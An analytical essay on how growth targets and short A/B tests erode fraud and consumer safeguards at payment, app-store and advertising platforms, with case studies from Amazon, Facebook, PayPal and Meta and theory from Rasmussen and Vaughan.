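# How Growth Targets Wear Down Safeguards in Consumer Platforms, and What This Predicts for AI Misuse Protections

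## What the safeguards do and why growth targets press on them

Consumer platforms are companies that offer payments, loans, apps or advertising to very large numbers of people, mostly through software, so no employee ever looks at the typical customer. A small share of customers use these services to steal, deceive or launder money. Safeguards are the checks, limits, reviews and refund rules meant to keep people from using the platform to cause harm. They also drive away some honest customers. Most platforms set growth targets, numerical goals for new users, payments, loans or revenue, and the staff responsible for meeting them always have a reason to want safeguards to turn fewer people away.

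Safeguards outside software face the same pressure. Engineers and sociologists who studied ferry and space shuttle accidents in the 1980s and 1990s described how ordinary pressure to save money and time weakens safeguards without anyone deciding to be reckless. Their explanation is still the main theory of how this happens.

### One customer, from sign-up to refund

Suppose Ruth downloads a payment app to send a $900 deposit to her new landlord. The app asks her to photograph her driving licence and then her face, and software compares the two. Banks call this identity check "know your customer". Some honest people fail it because their licence is worn or the light is bad, and others give up halfway through. Conversion is the share of people who complete a step the company wants them to take, such as signing up. Friction is any extra step or delay that makes some of them give up.

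Legitimate users often fail identity checks. The General Services Administration, which runs the US government's shared login service, tested several commercial products. The best turned away about 10% of legitimate users and the worst about half, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, so a check may lose more customers from some groups than from others.

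There is less evidence on people who give up. In a survey by FICO, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, 10% of respondents said they would abandon an account application altogether if the bank made them finish it at a branch, by phone or by post (*Do Identity Checks Stop People from Opening Bank Accounts?*). Such answers are a poor guide to what people actually do, but the industry acts as though the effect is real. *Elevate Digital Onboarding?*, by the consultancy Curinos, advises banks to remove "ID and verification frictions" and treats the identity check as a hurdle between the bank and a new account.

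If the check turns Ruth away, that is a false positive: the safeguard has wrongly blocked a legitimate customer. If it admits a thief with a forged licence, that is a false negative. (Specialists in face recognition use the words the other way round, because for them a "positive" is a successful match. Their "false negative rate" counts honest people turned away.)

A company can rarely reduce both errors at once with the tools it has. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems that judge whether an identity document is genuine. One met the target for stopping fakes and another met the target for not rejecting genuine documents, but none met both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Incode's system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes, according to Biometric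 Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

In a hypothetical month with 100,000 applicants, 1,000 of them carrying forgeries, those two rates mean the app would lose 594 honest customers and admit about 138 forgers. A stricter system that admitted half as many forgers but rejected 5% of genuine documents would keep out about 69 more forgers and lose another 4,356 honest customers. Whether the stricter system is better depends on what forgers do once admitted and who bears the harm.

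Suppose Ruth gets an account. When she sends the $900, automatic screening estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent, based on factors such as the age of her account and whether she has paid this person before. If the estimate is above a set level, called the blocking threshold, the app stops the payment. Ruth is sending a large sum from a new account to a stranger, just as the typical victim of a rental scam does. The app can therefore lose users like her, whose payments are legitimate but look unusual.

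The company may also set a limit, perhaps $500 a day for the first month, which loses customers with bigger legitimate bills. Or the screening software may raise an alert that an employee has to review. Some customers are lost because they can't wait for the review; a landlord, for example, may well let the flat to someone else in the meantime. When alerts arrive faster than staff can read them, the company builds up an alert backlog.

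Finally, if the landlord turns out to be a swindler who never owned the flat, a refund rule determines whether Ruth gets her money back. The rule does not block any payment, but it moves the loss onto the company, which gives the company a reason to care about the other safeguards. The company will also misjudge some claims, refusing some honest customers, who will leave angry, and paying some people who lied.

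When a company loses honest customers at any of these points, the loss quickly shows up in numbers that growth teams watch. If the app adds a selfie step on Monday, conversion falls on Monday. The thieves it let through last month are discovered later, through complaints, and sometimes the losses appear in another company's accounts. A manager with a quarterly target for new accounts may reasonably ask whether low-risk applicants really need the selfie, and quite often the right answer is yes. But the question comes back every quarter, and it is nearly always about removing a check.

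### Erosion, standing still and absence

Accounts of platform scandals tend to conflate three different histories. In the strict sense, erosion means that an existing safeguard weakens over time. Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, removed underwriters' checks from one of its loan programmes in 2007, according to evidence at a later civil trial. A safeguard can also stay the same while the business outgrows it. TD Bank admitted in 2024 that its transaction monitoring had barely changed for years. In other cases, the business never had an effective safeguard. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that Zelle, a bank-owned payment network, launched without effective protection against fraud.

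These problems leave different evidence. Erosion usually involves a decision, so there may be a memo, a date and somebody who objected. When a safeguard stands still while the company grows, nobody has to decide anything. For example, a review team may be able to read all 500 alerts that arrive each day. If the business and its alerts quadruple but the team does not grow, three quarters of the alerts go unread, even though the rules have not changed and every reviewer works as hard as before. Where a safeguard never existed, there is no earlier version to compare against, so one has to compare the company with its competitors or with what its own staff proposed at the time. Growth targets can contribute to all of these problems, but the theory of drift was developed to explain erosion and fits it best.

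### The theory of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) wanted to explain why severe accidents kept happening in systems that people had worked hard to make safe. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three limits, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes more than staff will bear, or operation becomes unsafe. Management pushes work away from bankruptcy, staff look for the way of working that takes least effort, and both pressures push work towards the safety limit. People also vary how they do a job from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to molecules jostling in a gas, and the two pressures turn this variation into a steady drift towards that limit.

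His point about layered defences matters most for platforms. When several safeguards cover the same danger, nobody notices a lapse in one because the others catch the problem, so under cost pressure the layers decay together. His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people at different times had added equipment to the ship, let lorries on with excess loads, carried too many passengers, moved the ship to a new route and pressed the crew for time. Each was saving money or time in their own part of the operation, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up.

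The payment app could easily go the same way. The sign-up team might loosen the identity check because screening will catch the thieves, while the screening team raises its blocking threshold because the identity check has already vetted everyone. Each team is right about how the other's safeguard worked when they last checked, but the other team has since weakened it.

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. He argued that safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they last, and that people tend to adapt to a wider margin until they have used it up. He thought it more promising to make the limit visible to the people working near it. That is hard on a platform because, as he remarked, a control system can do no better than its measurements, and false negatives surface late or never.

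A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, put his account into equations and reproduced the drift. This shows that the account is internally consistent, but it is not evidence of how often real organisations behave that way.

Rasmussen explains the direction of the drift but says less about why each step looks justified to the person taking it. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken studied that question after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. In *Challenger* (1988), they argued that repeated successes raise people's estimate of the chance of future success. In their account, engineers and managers, who pursue partly inconsistent goals, then fine-tune the system by trimming a margin that seems larger than necessary. Each adjustment makes success a little less likely, and they keep trimming until something serious fails.

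A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle flew 24 missions without a loss before the Challenger disaster. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, there would still have been a more than one-in-three chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38). A platform can measure changes in common harms, such as small card frauds, within weeks because it sees thousands of them. Rare and severe harms happen too seldom for that, so a long period without one is weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as 24 safe flights were for NASA.

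The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched Challenger despite having careful engineers and a formal review before every launch. Her answer was the "normalization of deviance", the process by which departures from a standard become part of how an organisation works. She introduced the idea in a 1996 book on the launch decision, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the warnings stopped alarming the engineers. Some were mixed, because a clean flight would follow a damaged one and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others came so often that they became routine, and the erosion began to seem like expected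 performance.

Staff followed the procedures, so they felt they had done all they could. The review before each launch relied on the project teams' own analysis and so confirmed their view of the risk, and the safety office got its money and authority from the agency it was supposed to check. Everybody knew about the seals, but the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, rewrote procedures and set up a new safety office, but the safety staff at its centres still drew their funding from the activities they oversaw. Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had struck shuttles before, and days after the accident the programme manager told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

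### Were the warnings only visible afterwards?

An obvious objection to these accounts is that they were written in hindsight. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) makes this argument, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow. Any complex system always contains small faults, such as stuck valves and obscured warning lights, and almost all of them cause no accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a handful of such faults happened to combine. Investigators could identify them later, but beforehand nothing distinguished them from countless others. Downer counts Vaughan among the theorists who treat accidents as failures of foresight, and he doubts that the accidents could always have been foreseen.

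The general problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened than one would have before. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, it distorts accident analysis because knowing the outcome makes it hard to imagine how else things might have gone. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, calls it a seemingly universal truth that early warning signals come to light after major accidents. This could be evidence of drift, or it could mean only that any large organisation's files contain warnings, whether or not an accident follows.

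The objection does not rule out Challenger as evidence, since engineers had warned about low temperatures before that launch. It is probably also weaker for payment fraud than for shuttles, because a platform can count frauds as they happen, before any scandal. But there is a logical problem that better records would not solve. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, a defence of one well-known accident model, Hopkins (2023) distinguishes a necessary cause, without which the accident would not have happened, from a sufficient one, which brings it about every time. Accident studies find necessary causes. That is enough for Hopkins, since preventing accidents only requires knowing what would have interrupted them, but it is not enough to predict which safeguards will weaken next.

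*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed a model in which firms cycle between attending to safety and letting it slip, and tested it on 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004 rather than starting from a single disaster. According to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review, companies ran more expansive clinical trials after a serious drug error. Then outside attention moved on, the absence of new failures created a false sense of security, and companies again put new products and cost cuts first. Drug companies differ from payment apps, but the pattern suggests that drift need not run in one direction until a disaster, as the older theory holds. A safeguard may tighten after a scandal and loosen as people forget it.

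### How good the evidence is

Outsiders learn about platform safeguards mostly from courts, regulators and journalists, and how far to trust a fact depends on how it became public. A fact is admitted when the company has conceded it, as TD Bank did in its guilty plea. Admissions are reliable, but lawyers negotiate the wording, which may leave out part of what happened. A fact is found when a court or regulator has ruled on it, and it can stand even if a higher court reverses the legal conclusion. Many regulators' orders rest on settlements in which the company neither admits nor denies the findings, and those findings deserve less weight than ones made after a trial.

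An allegation is one side's account, which nobody has yet tested. Leaked documents are harder to assess. Employees wrote them without expecting outside readers, so they can describe motives more frankly than court filings usually do. But somebody chose which pages to leak, the company usually disputes what they mean, and any projections in them are forecasts rather than measured results.

Most known cases of weakened safeguards came to light through scandal, so even perfect evidence about them would not show how often safeguards erode under growth pressure. Suppose fifty platforms end up in court over weakened safeguards. Erosion is the normal result if sixty companies faced the same pressure, but not if six thousand did, and the court files would look the same in both cases. A similar problem arises in hospital safety research, where *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* recommends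 that investigators establish how common a "deviation" is in ordinary work before they blame an accident on it. Hardly anyone outside the companies can do that for platforms. Court records also leave out the firm that loosened its identity check, saw no rise in fraud and kept the looser version, which was probably the right decision. The known cases can still show how a safeguard gave way and what people inside the company knew at the time.

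## Why product experiments favour removing a safeguard

Consumer platforms decide many product changes by experiment. In an A/B test, software shows some randomly chosen users the current version of a product and others a changed version, then compares what the two groups do. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too big to be luck must come from the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 specialists, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Safeguards such as selfie checks and password prompts can be tested the same way as the wording of a button.

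### How a test decides a release

Companies differ in how they turn experiment results into decisions, and they often don't write down their reasoning. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's formal rule. The team first names its success metrics, such as minutes of music played, at least one of which must improve by more than chance would explain. It also names guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. Deterioration metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, count against a release if the test shows that they got worse. Final checks confirm that the experiment ran properly.

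Although this procedure is not designed to work against safeguards, it can only measure effects that appear before the test ends, and most tests are short. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

### A harmful change that passes

Suppose the payment app from the previous section tests a version without the selfie step. (All the numbers here are invented.) Sign-ups rise from 60% to 62% of visitors, and fraud rises from 0.10% to 0.13% of accounts. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people a test needs in each group:

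n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

Here p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while limiting false alarms to 5%.

- Sign-ups: 16 × 0.61 × 0.39 / 0.02² ≈ 9,500 visitors per group
- Fraud: 16 × 0.00115 × 0.99885 / 0.0003² ≈ 204,000 accounts per group

Given that only about 60% of visitors open an account, an experiment needs roughly 35 times as many visitors to measure the effect on fraud as to measure the effect on sign-ups. An app with 20,000 visitors a week could measure the effect on sign-ups in a week, but would need nearly eight months to measure the effect on fraud.

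If the team stops after a week, it will have seen about six frauds in the old group and eight in the new one, assuming every fraud has been detected by then. The team can't conclude much from so few cases, because about one time in three, the version without the selfie would show no more frauds than the old version.

Suppose each customer brings $5 of profit and each fraud costs $1,000. Every 100 visitors produce two extra customers, worth $10, but the number of frauds also rises from 0.060 to about 0.081, which costs about $21. The company loses about $11 on every 100 visitors, even though the test result was positive.

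Removing the step can be the right choice. If each fraud cost $400, the extra harm would be about $8 and the change would be worth making. But the test results would look the same, so the team can't tell from them which situation it is in.

Five changes like this one, each raising fraud by 30%, increase fraud from 0.10% to 0.37% of accounts (0.10 × 1.3⁵). Each test compares the new version with the one just before it, which already contains the earlier increases, so no test measures the total increase. This is the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken described at NASA, but here each step is approved using a statistical test.

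The example also overstates how well the test detects fraud, because it assumes that frauds come to light quickly and are counted in the right group. In practice, a two-week test may end before victims notice anything, and losses at another company appear in neither group. If the victim is in the comparison group, the loss counts against the old version and shrinks the measured gap.

### How often short tests mislead

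Most people who run experiments professionally don't think short tests get the direction of an effect wrong. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement among workshop participants that effects rarely switch between positive and negative over time. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Ronny Kohavi and his colleagues at Microsoft wrote in 2012 that they "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The workshop participants also suspected that reversals are over-represented in published work because they make better stories.

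This is good evidence against a general claim that short tests mislead, but weaker evidence about safeguards. It mostly uses the company's own metrics, such as viewing and return visits, and two months is not long for fraud to appear. The participants also named exceptions, including changes to content quality.

In what may be the most direct test, Facebook randomly assigned some users to a "minimal integrity holdout", whose feed had fewer of the ranking rules that push down low-quality material. The rules against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts mattered most. After a month, as Sigerson and colleagues recount, these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by around 0.4%. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube made the opposite change, demoting "trashy" videos, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.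 A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had also looked good in A/B tests.

The harm at Facebook and YouTube eventually hurt the companies themselves by reducing activity, but the harm from purchases by children often did not affect the company at all.

### Children's purchases inside apps

Many free games sell virtual coins or acorns for real money. Asking for a password before each sale stops most purchases that a parent would not have approved, but it also interrupts adults who meant to buy. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against Apple, Google and Amazon over how they had handled unapproved purchases.

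The FTC (2014) alleged that Google began charging for items inside apps in 2011 without requiring a password. Google added a password prompt in the second half of 2012, but the prompt contained no information about the charge, and entering the password opened a 30-minute window in which a child could keep buying. Google staff called the problem "friendly fraud" and "family fraud". Apple asked for a password but, according to the FTC, did not tell parents that entering it allowed 15 minutes of unlimited purchases. Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints, including one from a parent whose daughter had spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel. Both companies settled, so no court tested these allegations. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million, and both agreed to get express consent before charging.

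Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014) reports that FTC commissioner Joshua Wright voted against the Apple settlement because the billing practices affected a "miniscule percentage" of customers. His point about proportion is fair, since every customer sees the prompt and few have a child who runs up a bill. For the same reason, an experiment on the whole customer base would have trouble detecting the harm.

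Amazon refused to settle, so more of its history is public. It too launched without a password requirement, in November 2011. By December, employees were writing that unlimited charges were "clearly causing problems for a large percentage of our customers" and that the situation was "near house on fire", according to the FTC's (2014) summary of the complaint. In March 2012 Amazon began requiring a password for single charges above $20, though a child could still make any number of smaller ones without it. One employee explained the threshold by remarking that a $99 purchase is much easier to get upset about than a $20 one. This suggests that staff were watching complaints more than unwanted charges, although such a threshold can be a sensible compromise. In July, emails again described a "house on fire".

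The FTC told Amazon in August 2012 that it was investigating the company. From February 2013 Amazon asked for passwords more often, but entering one often allowed another hour of purchases without a prompt, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*. Amazon argued that it had fixed the problem before the FTC sued in July 2014. Arent Fox's *Amazon Fights Injunction in FTC Action Over In-App Billing Practices* lists the protections Amazon cited, including automatic password prompts for first purchases, for rapid repeat purchases and in the apps that drew most complaints.

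These histories are mostly about a safeguard that was missing at launch and later added piece by piece. They show how hard it was to measure the harm from the missing password prompt, but they don't show a company using an A/B test to remove a working one.

A federal judge found Amazon liable in April 2016. Amazon had argued that its generous refunds meant customers had not been injured. In a passage quoted by the FTC, the judge answered that this "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", because many customers probably never knew they had bought anything. He also counted the time spent chasing refunds as an injury, and noted that 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and not received them (Carrier Management, 2016). Amazon also said that customers preferred a seamless experience, but the judge thought a clear request for consent at the start might well be more seamless than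 Amazon's unpredictable prompts.

Even then, nobody knew how many of the purchases were unauthorised. The FTC estimated that Amazon had charged about $86.5 million for purchases made without a password in apps where the risk of children buying things was high, and had refunded a little over $10 million. To guess how much of that $86.5 million was unwanted, the FTC used the rate at which users mistyped their passwords, about 42%, according to PYMNTS's *Judge*. Subtracting the refunds from 42% of the total gives roughly the $26.5 million that the FTC asked for. Fortune (2016) reported that the judge rejected that lump sum and ordered a year-long refund process. The case ended with up to $70 million available for refunds, according to Davis+Gilbert, a law firm.

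Facebook's records are closer to a real experiment. They come from a class action that parents brought in 2012, and a court unsealed them in 2019 at the request of the Center for Investigative Reporting (Newcomb, 2019, *Facebook Used Games to Make Money off Kids Without Their Parents' Permission*). Facebook stored a customer's card details after any purchase, so a child playing on the same account could then spend with one click.

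A Facebook employee examined three months of spending by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The Consumer Federation of America (2019), one of several advocacy groups that asked the FTC to investigate, reprinted the results. Users spent $3.6 million through 84,030 accounts that Facebook's reviewers had not flagged as suspicious. Facebook refunded 3% of it, and card companies returned another 9% as disputed payments (chargebacks). The employee counted the remaining 88% as "good" revenue because nobody had reclaimed it. The judge in the Amazon case later rejected the same inference.

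In autumn 2011 Facebook tested a safeguard that required minors to type the first six digits of the stored card before spending more than $75 at once, which a child without the card could not do. Refund demands and chargebacks were 27.8% in the test group, compared with 39.9% in the comparison group, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Could Have Stopped Young Kids From Spending Millions on Games*. Facebook never rolled out the safeguard. The documents do not give the reason, but an email from February 2012 points to a likely one. Rovio, the maker of Angry Birds, had asked why its refund rate was so high, and a Facebook employee found that about 93% of the refunds involved purchases by a child or someone else the cardholder knew. If Facebook built software to reduce these, he wrote, "we would most likely block good TPV", meaning total payment volume. An outline for a guide to game developers,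 in the Consumer Federation of America's set of exhibits, includes the topic "why you shouldn't try to block it" and advice not to focus on losses, since "virtual goods bear no cost".

The harm in this test was common and appeared early enough to measure. About 40% of purchases in the comparison group, by number or by value, ended in a dispute, and the experiment showed that the safeguard reduced disputes. Better statistics would therefore probably not have saved it. Staff could see both the drop in disputes and the drop in sales, but a child's unwanted purchase counted as a sale until somebody complained.

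Facebook settled in 2016 without admitting wrongdoing and promised changes, including a dedicated queue for refund requests from minors. Truthdig's *Facebook Is Still Letting Kids Get Duped* reports that in 2019 Facebook still allowed games a chargeback rate of 5% before penalising the developer, although the FTC treats anything over 2% as a red flag. Facebook replied that its overall chargeback rate for in-app purchases was well below 1%.

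### Guardrail metrics and their margins

One remedy is to make fraud a guardrail metric, so that a change cannot go out if fraud gets worse. How much this helps depends on the burden of proof. Under Spotify's rule, a deterioration metric stops a release only if the test demonstrates harm, which the payment app's one-week test would rarely do. A guardrail metric is stricter because the team has to show that any harm is smaller than the allowed margin.

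Being that strict takes a large sample when the harm is rare. Suppose the margin is 0.03 percentage points. By the same rule of thumb, the test would need about 178,000 accounts per group to reliably pass even a change with no effect on fraud. A one-week test yields about 5,700 per group. With so few, the tightest margin that a harmless change could usually pass is about 0.17 points, larger than the original fraud rate. At that margin, the version without the selfie would pass more often than not.

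Each added guardrail also makes a harmless change more likely to fail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only about a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Schultzberg and colleagues show that a company has to allow for this when it plans the size of a test, which in practice means including more users. A team short of users therefore has good reason to use few guardrails and wide margins. A company can also use a guardrail to limit a safeguard, as Meta did with an internal "revenue guardrail" that capped what enforcement against suspect advertisers could cost.

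### Longer comparisons

A long-running comparison group can detect accumulated damage with far fewer accounts. The company keeps a small random group of users on the original product while everyone else receives all the changes. Detecting the first step in the example, from 0.10% to 0.13%, took 204,000 accounts per group. Detecting the sum of all five, from 0.10% to 0.37%, takes only about 5,100 per group. The comparison cannot show which of the five changes did the damage, and engineers have to keep the old version working. Somebody senior enough also has to stop product teams from including the group in the next launch.

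Google's search advertising group used long experiments to study another harm that develops slowly. People who see many poor adverts may learn to ignore all adverts, which the researchers called "ads blindness". A short test would miss this, because showing more adverts increases clicks at first.

Running the test for longer was not enough. Over several months, seasonal and system changes shifted the immediate effect of the extra adverts by more than the learning effect the researchers wanted to measure. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways round this. In the first, they ended the treatment and showed both groups the same adverts again, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned. This method took months to produce a result.

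The second design gave results while the study was still running. Each day the researchers drew a fresh random set of browsers from a large pool that normally saw the ordinary adverts, and showed them the new version for that day only. They compared these with browsers that had seen the new version throughout, so the two sets saw the same thing that day but differed in their past exposure to it. Over studies that typically lasted about three months, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. It rose or fell with the quality of the adverts they had been seeing, a result the group also reported in a conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015).

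Google acted on the results by giving more weight to user satisfaction when ranking adverts, and over two years it cut the number shown on its mobile search pages by about half. The researchers say this was good for both users and the business. They are describing their own employer and give no revenue figures, but Google risked losing revenue by halving the adverts, which suggests it believed the results.

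Google had a strong reason to run these studies, because it loses money when users ignore adverts. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that experiments which randomise users are poorly suited to measuring effects on anyone else, such as advertisers or publishers. Running the experiments for longer does not change that. If a swindler uses somebody else's account to take a tenant's deposit, the tenant's loss will not appear in the results.

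## Who bears the loss and where platforms set the line for blocking

When fraud losses fall on outsiders, a company can wait for stronger evidence of fraud before it blocks a customer. If it considers only its own finances, it can calculate the best blocking threshold from two numbers.

### The break-even probability

Let G be what the company loses by blocking a good customer and L what it loses by admitting a bad one. If the probability that a customer is bad is p, blocking costs (1 − p)G on average, and admitting costs pL. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)G, which rearranges to:

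p > G/(G + L)

A merchant who earns $3 on a sale and loses $100 to a fraud should therefore block any order whose chance of fraud is above 3/103, or about 3%. Of every 100 orders at 3% risk, 97 are honest and earn $291 in total, but the three frauds cost $300.

Growth targets affect this formula through G. If the merchant also counts the profit from a new customer's later purchases and sets G at $50, the threshold rises to 33%. Counting those purchases may be correct, because customers do come back, but future profit is a forecast, and a manager who has to deliver new accounts has a reason to make it generous.

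The threshold for blocking also rises if somebody else pays for the fraud, even though the fraud is as common and as harmful as before. If a bank absorbs $90 of each $100 loss, a merchant earning $3 a sale should block only sales with more than a 23% chance of being fraudulent.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the company can only block or admit. Many companies also have milder options, such as spending limits or manual review.

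### PayPal paid for its own fraud

PayPal launched its payment service in October 1999. When a cardholder's dispute led to a chargeback, PayPal lost its fee and was liable for the whole payment, according to its *Amendment No. 6 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2002), filed before it sold shares to the public.

The filing contains enough detail to estimate PayPal's break-even threshold roughly. In the third quarter of 2001, the average payment was $51. Fees came to 3.2% of payment volume and processing costs to 1.3%, which left about 97 cents per payment. PayPal stood to gain 97 cents or lose $51 on an average payment, so the threshold was about 2%, or higher if PayPal counted a customer's future payments.

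PayPal's early losses were far more than it could afford. Between July and October 2000, a wave of fraud cost it $5.7 million in unauthorised card charges, almost two thirds of the year's total. In the third quarter it set aside $5.1 million for losses, five times what it earned in fees. The table shows what it set aside each quarter, with percentages calculated from the filing.

| Quarter | Payment volume | Set aside for losses | Share of volume |
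|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2000 | $249m | $2.6m | 1.04% |
| Q3 2000 | $423m | $5.1m | 1.21% |
| Q4 2000 | $544m | $3.3m | 0.61% |
| Q1 2001 | $643m | $3.1m | 0.48% |
| Q2 2001 | $747m | $2.4m | 0.33% |
| Q3 2001 | $925m | $4.2m | 0.45% |
| Q4 2001 | $1,206m | $5.1m | 0.42% |

The loss rate fell by about two thirds while volume nearly tripled. If the rate had stayed at 1.21%, PayPal would have had to set aside another $9.6 million in the last quarter of 2001, when it earned $3.2 million before non-cash expenses. In the first quarter of 2002, PayPal reported net income of $1.2 million, its first quarterly profit.

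PayPal limited new senders to spending $250 until they verified a bank account, and it locked accounts that looked suspicious. Salon (2001) reported that by February 2001 users were filling message boards with stories of locked accounts and ruined reputations. PayPal's representatives admitted that its methods were aggressive and that it had made mistakes, but argued that fraud justified the methods. Such complaints are to be expected when a company sets a very low threshold for blocking, because most of the people it stops are honest.

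PayPal also loosened a safeguard in June 2001, when it raised the $250 limit to $1,000. It later warned investors that losses might rise as a result. The loss rate rose from 0.33% to 0.45% in the quarter after the change, although the filing doesn't show how much of that came from the new limit. Fees rose by $10 million over the same quarter, for several reasons. Raising the limit may well have been the right decision, and PayPal was well placed to judge because both the extra fees and the extra fraud appeared in its own accounts.

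PayPal was under pressure from MasterCard as well as from its own fraud losses. Late in 2000 MasterCard threatened to cut it off unless it changed some of its practices immediately, according to a filing quoted in ruk.ca's *More on PayPal*, and MasterCard later fined it for excessive chargebacks. PayPal survived, but it reported in its filing that several competitors had closed or cut back sharply, largely because of this sort of fraud. So a company that bears fraud losses does not always build good safeguards in time, and one that fails to may not last long.

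### Meta's 95% rule

On advertising platforms, by contrast, a scammer who buys adverts is a paying customer. The victims are users, whose banks may or may not refund them. American Banker describes the legal fight over Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, as a fight over whether the platform, the bank or the victim bears these losses.

For an advertising platform, L is the cost of fines, lawsuits and annoyed users, minus what the scammer pays for adverts. If the scammer pays more than those costs, L is negative, and a company that cared only about its own money would never block anyone.

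Most of what outsiders know about Meta's thresholds comes from internal documents that Reuters described in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes has republished Reuters' stories, which won a Pulitzer for Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. If Meta had set that threshold by the formula, G would be 19 times L. Meta has never stated this ratio and may have chosen 95% for other reasons. If L rose tenfold and G stayed the same, the formula's threshold would fall to 19/29, or about 66%.

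A tenfold rise is plausible. One internal document put expected penalties for scam adverts at up to $1 billion. Another analysis estimated that possible European and British rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things.

The documents also show that little of the harm appeared in Meta's accounts. In December 2024 the company estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. It earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly $1.28 per thousand views. If one view in 780,000 led somebody to lose $1,000, victims lost as much as Meta earned.

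A Meta document from November 2024 says that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". It adds that the leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy and said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scam adverts. If that is true, Meta has a reason to remove them even without fines.

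A lower threshold would not catch every scam, because some fall outside Meta's rules. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a presentation. They included adverts for fake concert tickets.

### The case for a high threshold

Meta has a good reason to want near certainty before a ban. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being scammers. Banning them all would remove about 800 scammers, but also about 200 honest businesses, some of which may find most of their customers through Instagram.

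A ban can also hurt honest advertisers more than scammers. According to Rhode Island's complaint against Meta, a banned advertiser can return "in the time it takes to provide a new email address", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports. A real shop cannot so easily replace a name and a page that its customers know. (Verifying advertisers' identities would make it harder for scammers to return.)

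The owner of a wrongly banned shop bears a loss that Meta doesn't count, just as a scam victim does. In an invented example, an honest advertiser is worth $1,900 to the platform and a scammer costs it $100 on balance. The platform then loses money on average by banning anyone less than 95% likely to be a scammer, which matches Meta's threshold. If the scammer also takes $10,000 from victims, counting that loss lowers the threshold to 16%. If a wrongly banned business loses $5,000 of its own, counting that too raises it to 41%. The right threshold for society could be far below Meta's but still much higher than one that adds only victims' losses.

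Honest advertisers can also lose from a threshold that is too high. Scam adverts compete with theirs in the same auctions, and California's Santa Clara County alleges that this drives up prices for small businesses, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026). (BLB&G is one of the law firms working for the county.)

In 2024 Meta began charging more to advertisers who looked suspicious but fell below its threshold for a ban. Advertisers bid against each other for space, and with these "penalty bids" a suspect has to pay more to win. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly.

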